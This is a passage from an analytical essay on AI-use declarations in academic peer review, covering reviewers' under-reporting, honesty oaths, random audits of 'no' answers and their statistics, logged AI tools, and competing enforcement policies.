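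The obvious weakness of Wiley's promise is that a reviewer who dislikes AI can always find another fault, perhaps without realising why they were looking for one. Li offers no evidence that the promise has made authors more willing to disclose AI use. A conference could test its own promise by showing the declaration to a random half of each paper's reviewers and comparing their scores with the other half's.

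Venues can avoid relying on reviewers' good will by hiding declarations from them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding declarations of language help during review, because a declaration of AI translation can reveal that the authors are not native English speakers. Reviewers would lose little information they need. But if a venue hid only these declarations, authors would have a reason to describe heavier use as language help. Hiding every declaration until reviewers had submitted their scores would remove that reason, as long as reviewers could then revise their scores.

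Wiley has authors declare AI use in the cover letter, which only editors see. Li points out that this leaves readers uninformed. If Wiley already did this in 2025, the policy may also help explain why Cokyasar found far fewer declarations in Wiley's engineering articles than in Elsevier's.

Reviewers need a different promise, namely that area chairs will not discount a review or withhold an award because of AI use that the rules allow. A conference cannot extend this promise to forbidden uses without giving up the prohibition. To learn how common forbidden uses are, it has to ask reviewers anonymously, as ICML did.

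Anonymous answers cannot be linked to any particular review, so they can supplement signed declarations but not replace them. ICML surveyed reviewers two months after the decisions, when some were no longer sure which policy had applied to them. A short anonymous form that opened as soon as a reviewer submitted their last review would probably get more and better answers.

### Pledges and oaths

Moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top once seemed to be a free way to make people more honest. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in PNAS that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form rather than after. They based this on two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer who reported their mileage. Governments began to try the idea on their own forms.

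A 2012 finding that people report more honestly when they sign a declaration at the beginning instead of the end did not hold up. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six experiments with 5,794 people in total and found no benefit, although the team included all five researchers from the 2012 study. In that study's first experiment, signing at the beginning had reduced the performance people claimed by about one standard deviation. When the team repeated the experiment with 1,235 people, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, well within the range of chance.

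The team also published the old insurance data, and the blog Data Colada then showed that someone had fabricated them. The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher, a pattern real driving never produces. Customers' new odometer readings showed no sign of rounding, though their earlier ones did. Half of the earlier readings were near copies of the other half, in a different font. Data Colada could not tell from the data who was responsible. PNAS retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, as one of its authors notes in Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023).

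Kristal and colleagues tested where people sign a pledge. The evidence is more favourable on whether a pledge is better than none. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 oaths with no oath in an online game, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money and paid "tax" on whatever income they reported. Ten oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion.

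IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.9 points from honesty oaths, but the effect depended on the wording. The best oath named the exact behaviour, which was reporting the income from the task correctly, and the next best stated that misreporting was forbidden. Appeals to morality or social responsibility did surprisingly little. Having people retype the oath instead of ticking a box strengthened two of the oaths, including the best one.

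These results suggest that ICML's statement that reviewers had "strictly followed" their policy was too general. Reviewers might take more notice if they had to type "I did not ask a language model to identify this paper's strengths or weaknesses" just before submitting. However, the effect could easily be smaller than in the game, because players knew exactly what they had earned and risked little by admitting it, while reviewers may have forgotten what they did or may fear having their own papers rejected. The earlier experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an average effect of only 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of them the oath increased cheating. The paper also notes that previous research had found little evidence that oaths work outside the laboratory.

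Even a very good pledge would leave many false denials. In the hypothetical conference with 1,000 reviews, 290 of the 990 "no" answers were false. If a pledge halved the number of false denials, 145 of the remaining 845 "no" answers, or 17%, would still be false.

### Random audits

A venue can find out how many "no" answers are false by checking a random sample of them. It can then calculate

true rate = declared share + (1 − declared share) × share of audited "no" answers found false.

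Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews and reviewers declare AI use in 1% of them. An auditor checks 100 of the 9,900 "no" answers and finds that 29 are false. The estimated true rate of AI use is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.29, or 29.7%. The formula assumes all the "yes" answers are true, which matters little when there are so few.

With *d* as the declared share, *q* as the share of audited answers found false and *n* as the number of audits, the standard error is about

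(1 − *d*) √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

The table shows what this means for the example.

| "No" answers audited | Standard error (points) | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 17% to 42% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 21% to 39% |
| 400 | 2.2 | 25% to 34% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 27% to 32% |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many audits. But 100 audits are enough to show that a declared rate of 1% is far too low, which is more than most venues know now. Even if 100 audits found no false answers, up to about 3% of the "no" answers could still be false.

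The auditor must choose reviews at random. Checking only suspicious ones would catch more rule-breakers per hour of work, but would exaggerate how common they are. Refusals can also distort the estimate. If 20 of the 100 reviewers refuse to cooperate and the auditor finds 23 false answers among the other 80, the true rate among the 100 could range from 23%, if all the refusers were honest, to 43%, if none were. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

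An audit can also miss AI use. If it catches only 60% of the false answers it examines, finding 29 means there were about 48, and the true rate is 49% rather than 30%. Venues would have to estimate the share an audit catches, for instance by asking volunteers to write reviews with and without AI and checking which ones the auditor identifies as AI-assisted.

An audit large enough to measure AI use may be too small to deter reviewers from hiding it. If 100 reviews were audited and each audit had a 60% chance of exposing a false answer, a reviewer who falsely denied AI use in four reviews would have about a 2.4% chance of being caught. To deter a reviewer who doesn't mind lying, the penalty would have to be about 40 times what the reviewer would lose by declaring AI use. With 1,000 audits, the chance of being caught would rise to 22%, and the penalty would need to be only four to five times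 that loss. No venue appears to have published the results of a random audit of reviewers' "no" answers, so nobody knows how reviewers would respond.

### What an auditor could inspect

Text detectors are the cheapest tool for an audit, but they cannot show that a reviewer consulted a model before writing, and even the best sometimes misclassify permitted polishing as AI writing. An auditor therefore needs some record of how the reviewer worked.

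Many respondents to ICML's survey wanted the conference to provide an approved language model that logs its use. Kim and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, was exploring tools of its own in 2026. Such a tool could keep manuscripts confidential, give all reviewers the same access and block forbidden requests. Its logs would also show what a reviewer used it for, which is the hardest part of a declaration to judge from the text.

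But an empty log doesn't prove that a reviewer used no AI, because the reviewer may have opened ChatGPT in another window. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved. A logged tool is therefore much better for confirming that a reviewer used AI, and for what purpose, than for checking a claim that they didn't. Its main benefit may be that reviewers who want to follow the rules can now do so without giving anything up.

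The best evidence for a declaration that no AI was used is probably a record of the drafting. If the review form saved successive versions, an auditor could see whether a reviewer had built up the text over several hours or pasted it in at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, because many people write in a separate program and paste the result, and someone determined to cheat could retype a model's text. Xexéo suggests that declarations state whether prompts, logs and earlier drafts exist, so that an auditor would at least know what to ask for.

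An auditor could also phone the reviewer and ask about the paper. The call would test whether the reviewer understands the criticisms, not whether AI supplied them, but an editor may care more about the reviewer's understanding. One ICML respondent argued that a review still belongs to the reviewer "if the reviewer can personally defend every claim" in it.

All of these records intrude on reviewers' privacy. A chat log can show that a senior researcher had to ask what a standard term means, or that a reviewer's first opinion of a paper was unfair. Some of the academics who helped design DAISY suggested logging AI use as it happens, so authors would not have to reconstruct it later. Others worried that logging would turn reflection into monitoring, and one said disclosure should remain a "trust space".

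A venue could limit the harm of audits by telling reviewers about them before they agree to review, requesting only material about the paper in question, keeping that material from the area chair, and deleting it afterwards. It should also avoid putting the whole burden on honest reviewers. ICLR demands chat records only from reviewers who declare that AI helped to write or edit a review, so reviewers can avoid the demand by falsely answering "no". Random audits of "no" answers would reduce this incentive to lie.

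### Three positions on what to do

Some people want to keep declarations mainly as a norm and a record. They think declarations are worth having even if many people lie, because honest people learn what their colleagues expect and concealment becomes a clear offence. Glynn compares hiding AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and calls it "a lie". Mohapatra and Pruthi also point out that an author who declared AI editing has evidence to offer if a detector later flags the paper. If a particular model turned out to misjudge a certain kind of proof, an editor could look up which reviewers had declared using that model.

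Kim and colleagues also conclude that conferences that can't robustly enforce strict rules may do better to build norms, give concrete examples and reward good reviewing. A participant in the DAISY design sessions objected, "If someone doesn't state it and uses AI, how do you catch them?" Supporters of a norm can fairly reply that they aren't trying to catch anyone, provided that editors don't then treat a "no" as evidence that a reviewer worked without AI.

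Others favor detection. Yi Bu, who co-wrote the PNAS study of undeclared AI use, told The Scientist that publishers should promote responsible use of AI, with better infrastructure to detect and validate ethical uses. His team is developing models to detect and classify AI use in papers. The argument for detection is that norms alone have produced very few declarations, and that people who obey a rule are at a disadvantage if others can safely ignore it. ICML rejected 497 papers with almost no risk of a false accusation, which shows that enforcement is possible. A few respondents to ICML's survey wanted a complete ban, arguing that any permitted use gradually expands until a model writes the whole review.

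In The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman urges publishers not to buy detectors, which he calls notoriously unreliable. That criticism is out of date for the leading commercial products when a text is either purely human or purely AI-written. His stronger argument is that most publishers allow AI help with writing, and checking everyone's prose for it suggests that it is forbidden. Several ICML respondents praised the hidden marks but thought them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. Detection works best when the prohibition is clear and the people breaking it are careless, so it suits a venue that bans AI better than one that allows some uses and forbids others.

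The remaining option is to stop asking about AI and hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign. Many ICML respondents preferred this. They thought nobody can prevent reviewers from giving papers to a model, and some argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They suggested rejecting the papers of people who submit poor reviews, or banning them for several years. A false claim in a review does the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it, and an area chair can check the claim without knowing who wrote it. Publishing the reviews would let others check too. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers who thought open reviews could help deter AI-generated ones.

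This approach depends on people noticing bad reviews, and they often don't. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error the organisers had planted. In another experiment, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. If area chairs make the same mistake, they will be less likely to punish a long, fluent review from a chatbot than a short, honest one.

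Many respondents also thought conferences should assign reviewers fewer papers and match them better to their expertise, so that they have less reason to use AI. That would probably improve reviews under any of these policies, but it would not protect confidentiality. A reviewer can upload an unpublished manuscript to a chatbot that stores it and still write an entirely correct review. A conference that stopped asking about AI would therefore still need a rule about where reviewers may send manuscripts and a way to check that they follow it.
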